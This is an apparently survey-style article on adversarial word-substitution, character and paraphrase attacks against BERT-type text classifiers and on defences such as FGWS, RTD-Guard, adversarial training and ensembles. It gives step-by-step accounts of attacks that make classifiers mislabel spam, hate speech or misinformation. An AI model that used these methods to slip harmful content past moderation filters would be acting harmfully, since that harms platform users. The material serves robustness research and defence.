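# Defences against adversarial text attacks on classifiers: passive, random-noise, regularisation, adversarial-training and ensemble methods

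## Word-level and paraphrase attacks, and how defences are scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, social media platforms use them to find hate speech and false rumours, and companies use them to sort customer reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Many are fine-tuned neural networks, which are trained first on large amounts of raw text and then on examples with known labels. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a common starting point.

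Small changes in wording can alter the label a text classifier gives, even when the meaning stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a film review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" reversed the label a BERT classifier gave the review. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is called an attack. People who post harmful content have a motive to look for such texts, and researchers have published many attacks and defences. Some defences clean up the text before classification. Others change the network's training or structure, or combine several networks. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how the attacks work and how researchers count successes.

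### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for a text, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives. Internally the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every label, turns the logits into probabilities and returns the most probable label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences against word substitution, define an adversarial example x′ by two conditions:

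f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim rates how close two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest rating allowed. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also requires f(x) = y, meaning that the classifier labelled the original text correctly. Someone whose post already gets past the filter has no reason to rewrite it.

A program can check the first condition exactly, but the similarity condition is only a stand-in for human judgement. Researchers usually compute Sim by using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network, to turn each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and then measuring the angle between the two vectors. An attacker can change an image's pixels invisibly, but Morris and colleagues point out that two different texts can always be told apart, so a definition for text has to specify which differences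 are allowed. They list four kinds of constraint: on meaning, on grammar, on how many characters may differ, and on whether a reader would suspect tampering. A change that preserves the meaning can still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this when the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

### A synonym attack, step by step

Attacks can alter characters, words or whole sentences. Defence research has focused most on word-level attacks. The standard example is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It is a greedy attack, which means it decides on one word at a time and never revisits a decision.

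Take the review "The plot is dull and the acting wooden", and suppose that a classifier calls it negative with probability 0.97. (The probabilities and candidate words here are invented; the steps are TextFooler's.) The attack begins by finding out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

I(w) = F(x) − F(x without w)

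where F is the probability of the correct label. If the deletion alone flips the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability. Say that the score drops to 0.61 without "dull", to 0.82 without "wooden", and hardly moves without "plot" or "acting". "Dull" then has an importance of 0.36 and "wooden" 0.15. The attack discards very common words such as "the" and "is", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

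TextFooler then looks for replacements for "dull". Each word in the vocabulary has a vector, and TextFooler takes up to 50 of the words nearest to "dull" whose cosine similarity to it exceeds a threshold, 0.7 in the original experiments. Ordinary word vectors can place "worst" close to "better" because the two appear in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used vectors adjusted for finding synonyms. Suppose the list contains "boring", "dreary", "drab", "blunt" and "dullness". A part-of-speech check removes "dullness" because it is a noun, and the sentence encoder removes "blunt" because it changes the sentence's meaning too much.

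The attack submits the three sentences that remain. The classifier returns 0.98 with "boring", 0.88 with "dreary" and 0.64 with "drab". None flips the label, so the attack keeps "drab", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "wooden". Replacing it with either "stiff" (0.46) or "stilted" (0.38) brings the score below one half and flips the label. Among candidates that flip the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original, whatever its score. If that is "stiff", the result is "The plot is drab and the acting stiff", which the classifier labels positive. The attack has changed two of the eight words and sent 14 queries: one for the original, eight for deletions and five for candidates.

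Jin and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on 1,000 IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. Their attack queried the classifier an average of 1,134 times per review.

Later attacks mostly keep this rank-and-replace scheme but change its parts. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it, and takes replacements from a second copy of BERT, which proposes words that fit the sentence. This second model sees the original word, because with only "I like the" and a blank, "dog" would fit as well as "cat". BERT does not reliably distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks a dictionary filters out the antonyms. On IMDB, the attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% and needed 454 queries per review.

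Other attacks change characters within words. DeepWordBug, introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), ranks words by importance and makes small character edits to the top-ranked ones. TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) has four character edits and one word edit, and picks whichever most degrades the classifier's prediction. It can turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". Misspelling works because many classifiers keep a fixed dictionary and map every string outside it to a single "unknown" vector, so an important word loses its influence on the classifier even though a reader still recognises it.

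Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, replace the ranking step with LIME, a tool built to explain classifiers. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, gets the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. The attack then targets the words with the largest weights. In one example, changing "always take the trash out" to "permanently take the rubbish out" caused the classifier to label a sexist remark as inoffensive. Chai and colleagues use a version of this attack, called ExplainDrive, that edits text at several levels.

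### Paraphrase attacks

A paraphrase attack rewrites phrases or whole sentences. The attacker may change the grammar or merge, split or move words, as long as the new text keeps the message. Large language models have made such rewriting easy. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, an attack that uses them.

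TREPAT splits a text into sentences and, where they are long, into phrases of at least 60 characters. A language model rephrases each fragment, for example in a more formal or casual style. A full rephrasing usually contains more changes than the attack needs, so TREPAT compares it with the original and breaks it into separate edits. In an example from Przybyła and colleagues, a small model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The comparison gives three edits: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". TREPAT tries these singly and then in combination, using beam search to keep the five most damaging versions at each stage and build on them. If the edits run out before the label flips, the language model rephrases the best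 version so far and the process repeats.

The last of the three edits is a synonym swap, but the middle one is not, and the difference matters for defences. In a word-substitution attack, every word w of the text has a synonym set S(w), and the attacker chooses one member of S(w) for each position. The new text therefore has the same number of words as the old one, in matching positions. The number of possible attacks on a text is the product of the sizes of its synonym sets, which is finite, so a defender who knows the sets can sample from the attacks or reason about all of them. Synonym substitution cannot turn "is resulting in", which has three words, into "has caused", which has two. Adding "caused" to the synonyms for "resulting" would only yield "is caused in". A defender cannot list every paraphrase of a sentence, and the usual measure of how much an attacker has changed, the share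 of positions holding a different word, stops making sense once the two texts differ in length.

In a blind test, two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the strongest rival attack in each setting. Where they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT, despite its freer rewriting, kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. In fact-checking, however, they judged the rival's language more natural about 60% of the time.

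### What the attacker can see

The attacks above assume different levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each word's vector changes. Li and colleagues built a white-box version of TextBugger that ranks words by gradient, without deleting any.

An attacker with score access can only submit texts and read the classifier's probabilities. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug, TREPAT and the second version of TextBugger all work this way. Papers usually call this setting black-box, which can mislead, because the attacker can tell from the probabilities that a substitution such as "drab" is helping well before the label changes.

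An ordinary platform user sees only the label, that is, whether the post went up. Deleting one word seldom flips a label, so TextFooler would have almost no information for ranking words. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, cite two attacks designed for this setting, TextHoaxer and TextHacker, both from 2022. But most published success rates are for attackers who have more information than a typical user. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge this about their own attack. They chose score access partly so that platforms could test their filters with the tool while malicious users could not run it directly. Testing a defence against attackers who know about the defence itself, not just the classifier's outputs, requires adaptive attacks.

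### The four measures

Li and colleagues score every defence in their benchmark on four measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts it still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attack turns into errors. The query count is the average number of texts the attacker submits per attempt, and a higher count means the attack takes more effort.

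Suppose that a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 texts correctly before an attack and 190 afterwards.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |
| Accuracy under attack | 190 / 1,000 | 19% |
| Attack success rate | (940 − 190) / 940 | about 80% |

These are close to real figures. Li and colleagues report 94.5% clean accuracy for an undefended BERT on AG News, a collection of short news items in four subject categories. Under TextFooler, accuracy falls to 19.1%, and the attack has a success rate of 79.6% at 317 queries per text.

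The attack success rate depends on which texts are in the denominator. The classifier got 60 texts wrong before the attack, so these are not successes for the attacker, and *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) explicitly excludes such texts. Dividing by all 1,000 texts would give 75% for the same attack. Kumbam and colleagues report a different figure, accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, which is one minus the success rate. In the example it is 190/940, or about 20%.

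An attack can also have a low success rate against a classifier that performs poorly overall. Suppose that with one defence, a classifier labels 940 texts correctly before an attack and 470 under attack, so the attack's success rate is 50%. With another defence, it labels 800 correctly before the attack and 420 under attack, a success rate of 47.5%. The second defence has the better success rate, but the classifier labels fewer texts correctly with it, both before the attack and under it.

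### Why the limits on the attacker change every figure

Every experiment limits the attacker, who could otherwise replace the whole text. Li and colleagues set four limits in their benchmark. The altered text's similarity to the original must be at least 0.84. A word may have at most 50 candidate replacements. The attack may change at most 30% of the words in AG News items, which average 44 words, and 10% in IMDB reviews, which average 208. The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the length of the text.

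Stricter similarity limits can eliminate most of an attack's successes. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler changed a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so classifying the second version as negative is hardly a mistake. Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but requires closer synonyms and greater sentence similarity, and adds a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

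Constraints can also change which of two attacks performs better. TextFooler had higher reported success rates than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which recombines altered texts. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic attack succeeded more often. TextFooler's higher rates had come from looser rules about what counts as a synonym.

The query limit has just as strong an effect. For an average AG News item, Li and colleagues' cap is 2,200 queries. Przybyła and colleagues allow 50, because social media sites seem to accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. In their test on news articles averaging 709 words, BERT-Attack would have needed hundreds of queries just to rank the words, and it never fooled the BERT classifier. A simple version of TREPAT, which submits whole rephrasings without breaking them into edits, changed the classifier's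 decision on 30% of the articles. At 250 queries, the advantage began to shift to a word-replacement attack designed for unlimited access.

An accuracy under attack of 60% therefore means little unless it is reported with the limits on the attack, which the attack's name does not specify. TFAdjusted succeeded less than 20% of the time for Morris and colleagues, but Chai and colleagues report a 58% success rate against a BERT rumour detector, on different texts.

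### Fine-tuned classifiers remain vulnerable

Recent studies still find undefended classifiers easy to fool. Chai and colleagues ran four attacks (DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted, TREPAT and ExplainDrive) against BERT on PHEME, a collection of tweets about news events, with success rates of 44% to 75%. Singh and colleagues used a genetic word-level attack with score access, which cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on short film reviews but only from 95.1% to 73.2% on AG News. Their attack sets no minimum similarity and changed about a fifth of the words in the film reviews, sometimes clumsily, such as by replacing "the" with "per".

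In Alajmi and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of five fine-tuned classifiers of Arabic tweets by an average of 76 percentage points. This probably overstates the classifiers' weakness, because the paraphrases came from a summarising model and scored only about 0.61 for sentence-encoder similarity to the originals. One example shortens a sentence about a friend who comforts you in hard times to a fragment that omits the comforting. Przybyła and colleagues found that larger classifiers, built on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, were not consistently harder to fool than BERT.

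## How defences are sorted into families

Most researchers sort defences by what they change: the input, the training, the network's structure or the number of networks. Others sort them by whether a defence has a mathematical guarantee. Many individual methods belong to different families under different schemes, and researchers sometimes use one term for different things. For example, "ensemble-based" can mean that several networks classify one text or that one network classifies several versions of it.

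### Passive and active defences

Chai and colleagues first divide defences into passive and active, following a 2022 survey by Qiu, Liu, Zhou and Huang. A passive defence detects or corrects suspicious text without changing the classifier. A spelling corrector that runs before the classifier is a simple example. An active defence changes the classifier, its training or the number of classifiers.

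Chai and colleagues divide active defences into three families, according to the stage of building a classifier that each one targets. Structure-based methods target the network's design, which fixes the set of functions it could compute, known as its hypothesis space. Learning-based methods target training, which picks one function from that set by adjusting the network's parameters. Ensemble methods target an optional final stage, in which a developer combines several trained networks.

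Learning-based methods fall into three subgroups. Ordinary training minimises a loss L(f(x), y), which measures how far the classifier's output for a text x is from the correct label y. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss:

L(f(x), y) + βR

where R is large for models that lack some wanted property, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Adversarial training keeps the loss but changes the input, so that the classifier also learns from altered texts x′ chosen to make L(f(x′), y) large. Random-noise methods alter texts too, but at random, without looking for the most damaging change. They do so during training and again when classifying a new text, and then combine the predictions on the random variants.

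Chai and colleagues chose thirteen existing methods as baselines, the defences against which they measured their own.

| Family | Baseline | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | LLM-puri | Prompts a large language model to rewrite the text without the attack |
| Passive | Det&Res | Detects altered text and restores it |
| Random noise | SAFER | Makes variants by replacing words with synonyms |
| Random noise | MASKFil | Makes variants by hiding words and having a language model fill the gaps |
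| Regularisation | FTML | Moves the vectors of synonyms together and those of other words apart |
| Regularisation | OutReg | Aligns the outputs for a clean text and its adversarial version |
| Regularisation | FIM | Penalises directions in which the output is very sensitive |
| Adversarial training | AT | Adds adversarial examples to the training set |
| Adversarial training | MRAT | Trains on blends of clean and adversarial texts |
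| Adversarial training | FAT | Alters word vectors quickly during training |
| Ensemble | ARText | Combines several models with adversarial training |
| Ensemble | ARDEL | Uses a further model to weight the others |
| Ensemble | EnsSel | Selects the predictions with the least uncertainty |

Two of these, AT and EnsSel, come from image classification. The ensemble baselines combine BERT with four related networks, and the other baselines protect only BERT.

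The table omits structure-based methods. Chai and colleagues review several, including one that adds a generative network to move the internal representation of an adversarial text towards those of clean texts. They left these methods out of their experiments because such methods alter the detector's design, while their own leaves existing detectors intact. They also argue that structure matters less than training, because a large network can already compute many robust functions and a better structure does not guarantee that training will find one. This argument is a reason to study training, but without a test it does not show that structural defences work less well.

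### Where the families overlap

These families overlap more than the table shows. OutReg counts as regularisation, although it trains on pairs of clean and adversarial texts. FAT counts as adversarial training but alters word vectors directly, so it needs no texts made by an attack. MRAT's full name, "mixup regularized adversarial training", refers to two families, and ARText would fit under adversarial training as well as under ensembles.

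In a later experiment, Chai and colleagues compared their own detector with baseline methods. The detector generates variants of a text, combines predictions and has its own training procedure. To make the comparison fair, they listed which of these processes each baseline already had and added the missing ones.

| Family | Generates variants | Combines predictions | Has its own training procedure |
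|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Yes | No | No |
| Random noise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regularisation | No | No | Yes |
| Adversarial training | No | No | Yes |
| Ensemble | ARDEL only | Yes | Yes |

Regularisation and adversarial training have identical rows, so they differ only in what the training procedure does. Passive and random-noise defences differ only in the last column. The "No" for combining predictions in the random-noise row is odd, because Chai and colleagues describe the family as including that step. They gave both random-noise baselines a separate weighting method to combine the predictions on the variants.

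### Empirical and certified defences

In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues sort twelve defences into certified and empirical ones. Certified defences offer a proof, called a certificate, that no permitted change to a given text can alter the prediction. Empirical defences have worked against particular attacks in experiments, but a better attack might still defeat them.

The certified group contains two techniques. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce under any allowed substitution. Randomised smoothing classifies many random variants of a text and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the predictions. The empirical group contains three kinds of training: adding adversarial texts to the training data, making small changes to word vectors, and searching the region spanned by the vectors of a word and its synonyms.

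Li and colleagues also record four yes/no properties for every method.

| Property | Meaning | Methods that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded perturbations | Changes to word vectors stay within a fixed size | PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT |
| Synonym-agnostic | Needs no list of synonyms prepared in advance | The same four methods and RanMASK |
| Structure-free | Works with different network architectures | All except the two interval-bound methods |
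| Ensemble-based | Combines several predictions to produce its result | DNE, SAFER, RanMASK |

A method can have several of these properties at once, so the scheme does not force it into a single family. The synonym column matters in practice because a platform cannot control which synonyms an attacker will use. But the scheme covers only defences that alter training or aggregate predictions, so it has no group for a spelling corrector or a detector that screens incoming posts.

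### Schemes based on technique

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts natural language processing (NLP) defences into three main groups: adversarial training, perturbation control and certification. Perturbation control covers methods that identify or correct altered inputs, and methods that restrict the direction in which training may move word vectors. A miscellaneous group covers the rest.

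In this survey, regularisation is a branch of adversarial training, alongside data augmentation and training with human-written examples. The survey has no ensemble family, so defences that use several models are spread across other families. Goyal and colleagues classify a method that trains a diverse set of networks as adversarial training, and one that compares the predictions of several reference models as perturbation control.

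*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps those three groups and adds regularisation as a fourth. It defines regularisation as adding terms to the loss without generating adversarial examples or relying on a prepared synonym list. This definition excludes two of Chai and colleagues' three regularisation baselines, because FTML needs synonym sets and OutReg needs adversarial examples.

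PURE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, does not fit easily into any of their four groups. It inserts a module that removes the direction in which a text's word vectors vary most, then trains the network in the usual way. It does not use attacked texts, add a penalty to the loss, certify robustness or look for tampering. In Chai and colleagues' scheme, it would be a structure-based defence.

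*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into training, ensembling and denoising. Denoising here means moving the network's internal representation of an adversarial text closer to that of a clean one. The denoising group includes the generative-network method that Chai and colleagues call structure-based. Both labels are accurate, because the method changes the structure by adding a network whose purpose is denoising.

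*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) divides defences more simply, into robust prediction, which aims at the correct label despite an attack, and adversarial detection, which aims to recognise an altered text and then reject or repair it. This division resembles the active/passive one but focuses on the output. If a detector rejects a text instead of repairing it, the text gets no label, so calculating the detector's accuracy under attack requires a rule for counting rejections.

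In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) offer another three-way split, into adversarial training, certified defences and input transformation. Their example of input transformation is the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which replaces all synonyms of a word with the same code before the text reaches the network. Yang and colleagues say that SEM leaves the model's architecture and training process unchanged, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite synonym encoding as a defence that modifies the architecture. The classification depends on whether the encoder is treated as part of the classifier or as a separate program in front of it.

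### Methods that change family

Different researchers give several well-known methods different labels. In the table below, a dash means that the scheme's source does not clearly place the method.

| Method | Chai and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Goyal and colleagues | Li, Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Random noise | Certified; ensemble-based | Certification | Ensembling | Perturbation control |
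| Masking and refilling | Random noise | – | – | Ensembling | – |
| InfoBERT | – | Adversarial training | Adversarial training | Training | Adversarial training; regularisation |
| ASCC | Regularisation | Adversarial training | Adversarial training | – | Adversarial training; perturbation control; certification |
| FTML | Regularisation | – | Perturbation control | – | – |

Papers place *SAFER* (2020) in different families. Its subtitle describes the method as "a structure-free approach for certified robustness", and Li et al. and Goyal et al. also describe it that way. Goyal et al. discuss it under interval bound propagation, but explain that it overcomes limits of that technique. Chai et al. classify it by its random synonym replacements, and Li, Zhou et al. by the step that combines predictions. Wang et al. call it ensemble-based in the introduction to their paper, but in their review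 of defences they cite it under perturbation control, as a method that uses synonyms to neutralise an attack.

InfoBERT adds two terms to the training loss of a BERT-type model. One discourages the network from keeping information that the task does not need, and the other favours features of individual words that are hard to disturb. These terms make it a regularisation method. Li and colleagues also list it among methods that add small perturbations to word vectors during training, which makes it an adversarial-training method too. Wang and colleagues cite it under both headings.

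Masking and refilling goes by even more names. The procedure hides some words and has a masked language model, a network trained to guess missing words from context, fill the gaps. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the source of the MASKFil baseline, calls this purification, meaning that it removes an attack from the input. The paper also describes the masking as injecting random noise into several copies of the text.

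*Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), the source of LLM-puri, treats masking and refilling as the only earlier purification method for text. Chai and colleagues nevertheless class masking and refilling as an active defence and LLM-puri as a passive one. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, call their version "stochastic purification" and present it as a bridge between certified and empirical defences. Zhang and colleagues mask and refill a text to detect whether someone has tampered with it, based on how much the classifier's response changes, without retraining the classifier.

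ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) replaces a word's vector with a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors, chooses the weights to mislead the classifier, and trains on the result, so Yang and colleagues call it adversarial training. Chai and colleagues cite the ASCC paper as the source of OutReg because they focus on how the method aligns outputs for clean and adversarial texts. Wang and colleagues cite the paper under three of their four groups, including certification, but Li and colleagues list ASCC as an empirical defence.

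Goyal and colleagues put FTML under perturbation identification, but FTML does not inspect a new text for signs of an attack. It adjusts word vectors during training by adding a term to the loss. Yang and colleagues, who developed it, call it a robust training method, a description that fits Chai and colleagues' classification much better.

### Questions that settle a placement

Most of these disputes arise because people are answering different questions about the same method. It helps to ask what the defence changes, when it changes it, and whether one model or several produce the final prediction.

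The last question needs some care because a defence can combine predictions across texts or across models. Chai and colleagues' detector does both. With M models, an original text and N rewritten versions, it produces a grid of M × (N + 1) predictions, with a row for each model and a column for each version of the text. An undefended classifier fills one cell, SAFER fills one row because it runs one model on many versions, and ARText fills one column because it runs several models on the same text. Of SAFER and ARText, only ARText is an ensemble if the term means several separately trained models.

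| Family | What changes | When | What produces the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The input | At classification | The existing classifier, usually on a corrected text |
| Random noise | The input, at random | In training and at classification | One model on many variants |
| Structure-based | The network's design | Before training, with effects at classification | One redesigned model |
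| Regularisation | The training loss | In training | One model |
| Adversarial training | The training inputs | In training | One model |
| Ensemble | The number of models | In training and at classification | Several models |

The family that masking and refilling belongs to depends on how a developer uses it. It is a passive defence if it repairs incoming texts for an unchanged classifier, and a random-noise defence if the classifier also trains on randomly refilled texts and its final answer combines many variants. Zhang and colleagues' detector is also passive. SEM is an active defence even if its encoder is a separate program, because the classifier has to be trained on encoded text.

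Methods that change both the loss and the training inputs can be classified by what would remain without the altered inputs. InfoBERT would keep its two added loss terms, so regularisation is a reasonable main label. OutReg would have no adversarial output to align with the clean one, so by this test it belongs with adversarial training, contrary to Chai and colleagues' table.

Whether a defence has a certificate is not one of the three questions. SAFER gets its guarantee from random variants, while interval bound propagation gets one by adding a worst-case bound to the training loss. Calling both "certified" is useful for someone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't show how differently they work. It is therefore better to treat a certificate as a property that methods in different families may have, like the properties in the yes/no columns of Li and colleagues' benchmark.

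Some defences belong to more than one family. DiffuseDef starts with an adversarially trained network, inserts a layer that removes noise, and averages ten randomly altered versions of the text's internal representation before classifying it. It therefore counts as adversarial training, a structural change and a random-noise defence. Li, Zhou and colleagues call the averaging step ensembling, but only one classifier makes the prediction.

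## Passive defences: detecting, restoring and rewriting the input

Passive defences leave the classifier unchanged, so a developer can use them to protect a model that is expensive to retrain or that another company runs and sells access to. They may reverse small edits, flag suspicious texts, replace suspicious words or rewrite every input.

### Undoing changes to characters

A spelling corrector turns "immgrants" back into "immigrants", and Chai and colleagues consider passive methods effective against such misspellings. Attackers can also make subtler changes. They can replace the letters of "trash" with near-identical Cyrillic or Cherokee letters, or insert zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen but change the string the network receives.

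In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested a short clean-up program on nine classifiers that detect AI-written text. The program deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and applies standard Unicode normalisation. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters, and all nine classifiers returned to their pre-attack performance. After it replaced the look-alike letters, the classifiers caught between 86% and 104% as many machine-written texts as they had without an attack.

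Unicode's full list, a longer table with 1,861 such pairs, worked less well. It maps many different characters to the same letter, so it altered 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the short table. Four of the nine classifiers then wrongly flagged more human writing.

Neither table helps against synonym substitution, because each substitute is a correctly spelled word. Defences against word-level attacks need some other sign of tampering.

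### FGWS: rare words as a warning sign

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that word frequencies can help detect adversarial substitutions. In attacks on IMDB reviews, a genetic algorithm typically replaced words that occurred more than 600 times in the classifier's training data with words that occurred about 40 times.

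Their detector, FGWS, reverses this tendency. It selects every word w for which φ(w), the natural logarithm of the number of times w occurs in the training data, is below a threshold δ. For each selected word, it collects synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and nearest neighbours from a set of word vectors. It then substitutes the most frequent candidate if that candidate is more frequent than the original word.

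Call the incoming text X and the result X′. If y is the label that the classifier gives X, and F_y is the probability of that label, FGWS flags X when

F_y(X) − F_y(X′) > γ

where γ is a second threshold. In one example, the original text was "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS, a synonym attack that ranks words partly by how much their best substitute lowers the classifier's confidence, changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous". RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, then labelled the text negative with a probability of 56.3%. FGWS put "smart" and "sweet" back, and the probability of the negative label fell to 0.1%. A drop that large sets off the alarm.

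Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a validation set. They chose δ using texts they had attacked with a simple synonym method, so setting up the detector requires some attacked texts. On IMDB, FGWS detected 81.5% of the successful adversarial texts from the genetic attack and 76.4% of those from PWWS, and falsely flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. It did worse on SST-2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews, where it detected 57.0% and 65.6% respectively and falsely flagged 11.4% of unaltered texts. Short texts contain fewer words from which to recover the meaning if FGWS makes a bad substitution.

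Rarity is an imperfect sign of tampering because names and specialist terms are also rare in training data. In one false alarm, an unaltered review mentions a Tony Hawk skating video set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS replaced "hawk" with "pitch" and "techno" with "music", among other changes, and the classifier's label switched from negative to positive.

### RTD-Guard: words that do not fit the sentence

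*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds substituted words with a language model instead of a frequency list. The model is the discriminator from ELECTRA, a pair of networks trained together. The generator fills gaps in sentences with plausible words, and the discriminator learns to tell which words the generator replaced. This task is similar to spotting a synonym attack, so *RTD-Guard* uses the discriminator without further training.

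RTD-Guard works in four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each word or word fragment a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier processes the original text and the masked one.
4. The program squares the change in the probability of the original label and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

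In one news item about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". BERT then classified the item as world news instead of science and technology, with a probability of 0.54. After RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, BERT assigned the correct label with a probability of 0.96. The probability of "world news" therefore fell by at least 0.5, a squared change of at least 0.25.

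An alternative is to mask the words that matter most to the prediction, using the classifier's gradients to find them. Masking several of these words in an unaltered text causes false alarms, because they often carry the meaning. The words that the discriminator scores as most suspicious in such a text are more often names and rare terms, which usually matter less to the label.

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on BERT classifiers for AG News, IMDB and Yelp restaurant reviews. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of unaltered texts, it caught 96.3% to 100% of attacked texts. The table shows the results for AG News. BAE is an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements.

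| Attack on AG News | Caught by FGWS | Caught by RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 64.1% | 100% |

FGWS caught far fewer texts from BAE and TFAdjusted, probably because these attacks' substitutes tend to be more common words. The discriminator also checks whether a word fits its context, so it can detect a common word in the wrong place. It works only in the language it was trained on.

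RTD-Guard roughly quadruples processing time, although Zhu and colleagues describe the overhead as marginal. On one graphics card, it took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 AG News items (about 14 milliseconds each), compared with 8.9 seconds (about 4 milliseconds each) for the classifier alone. FGWS took 78.3 seconds.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be a heavy burden on a large platform. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts are adversarial. A detector that catches 98% of them finds 98, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary posts, so only about one flagged post in eleven is an attack. A detector with a stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. When Mozes and colleagues allowed false-alarm rates of 1% or 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacked texts on IMDB, depending on the attack and the threshold.

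### Restoring the flagged text

A detector flags a text as suspicious, but the platform still needs a label for it. Some methods, including Chai and colleagues' baseline Det&Res, therefore try to recover the original wording. An earlier method, DISP, does this with two BERT-based networks. One marks the words that seem altered, and the other estimates the word vectors that should replace them.

FGWS can also be used in this way, since it already produces a version of the text with more common words. On IMDB reviews attacked by PWWS, this version raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%, compared with 68.7% for DISP. Applying the substitutions to unaltered texts reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

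Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, built a detector and a corrector around saliency, a measure of how strongly each word affects the classifier's output. The simplest version is the gradient

r_i = ∂F_y / ∂w_i

where w_i is the vector of the i-th word and F_y is again the probability of the predicted label. Attacks concentrate on words with a strong influence, so Shen and colleagues expected the pattern of saliencies across an attacked text to look unusual. TextShield calculates saliency in four ways and passes each set of values to a small network that reads sequences. A final layer combines the four outputs into a decision on whether the text is adversarial.

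If the answer is yes, the corrector selects every word whose saliency R_i satisfies

R_i > R_min + β(R_max − R_min)

Here R_i is the size of the simple gradient, and R_min and R_max are its lowest and highest values. A β of 0.4 worked best in the tests. The corrector replaces each selected word with its most frequent synonym, and the classifier labels the result. Texts that the detector does not flag keep their original label.

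When Shen and colleagues had the corrector replace low-frequency words instead of words chosen by saliency, accuracy on attacked texts was 7 to 11 points lower.

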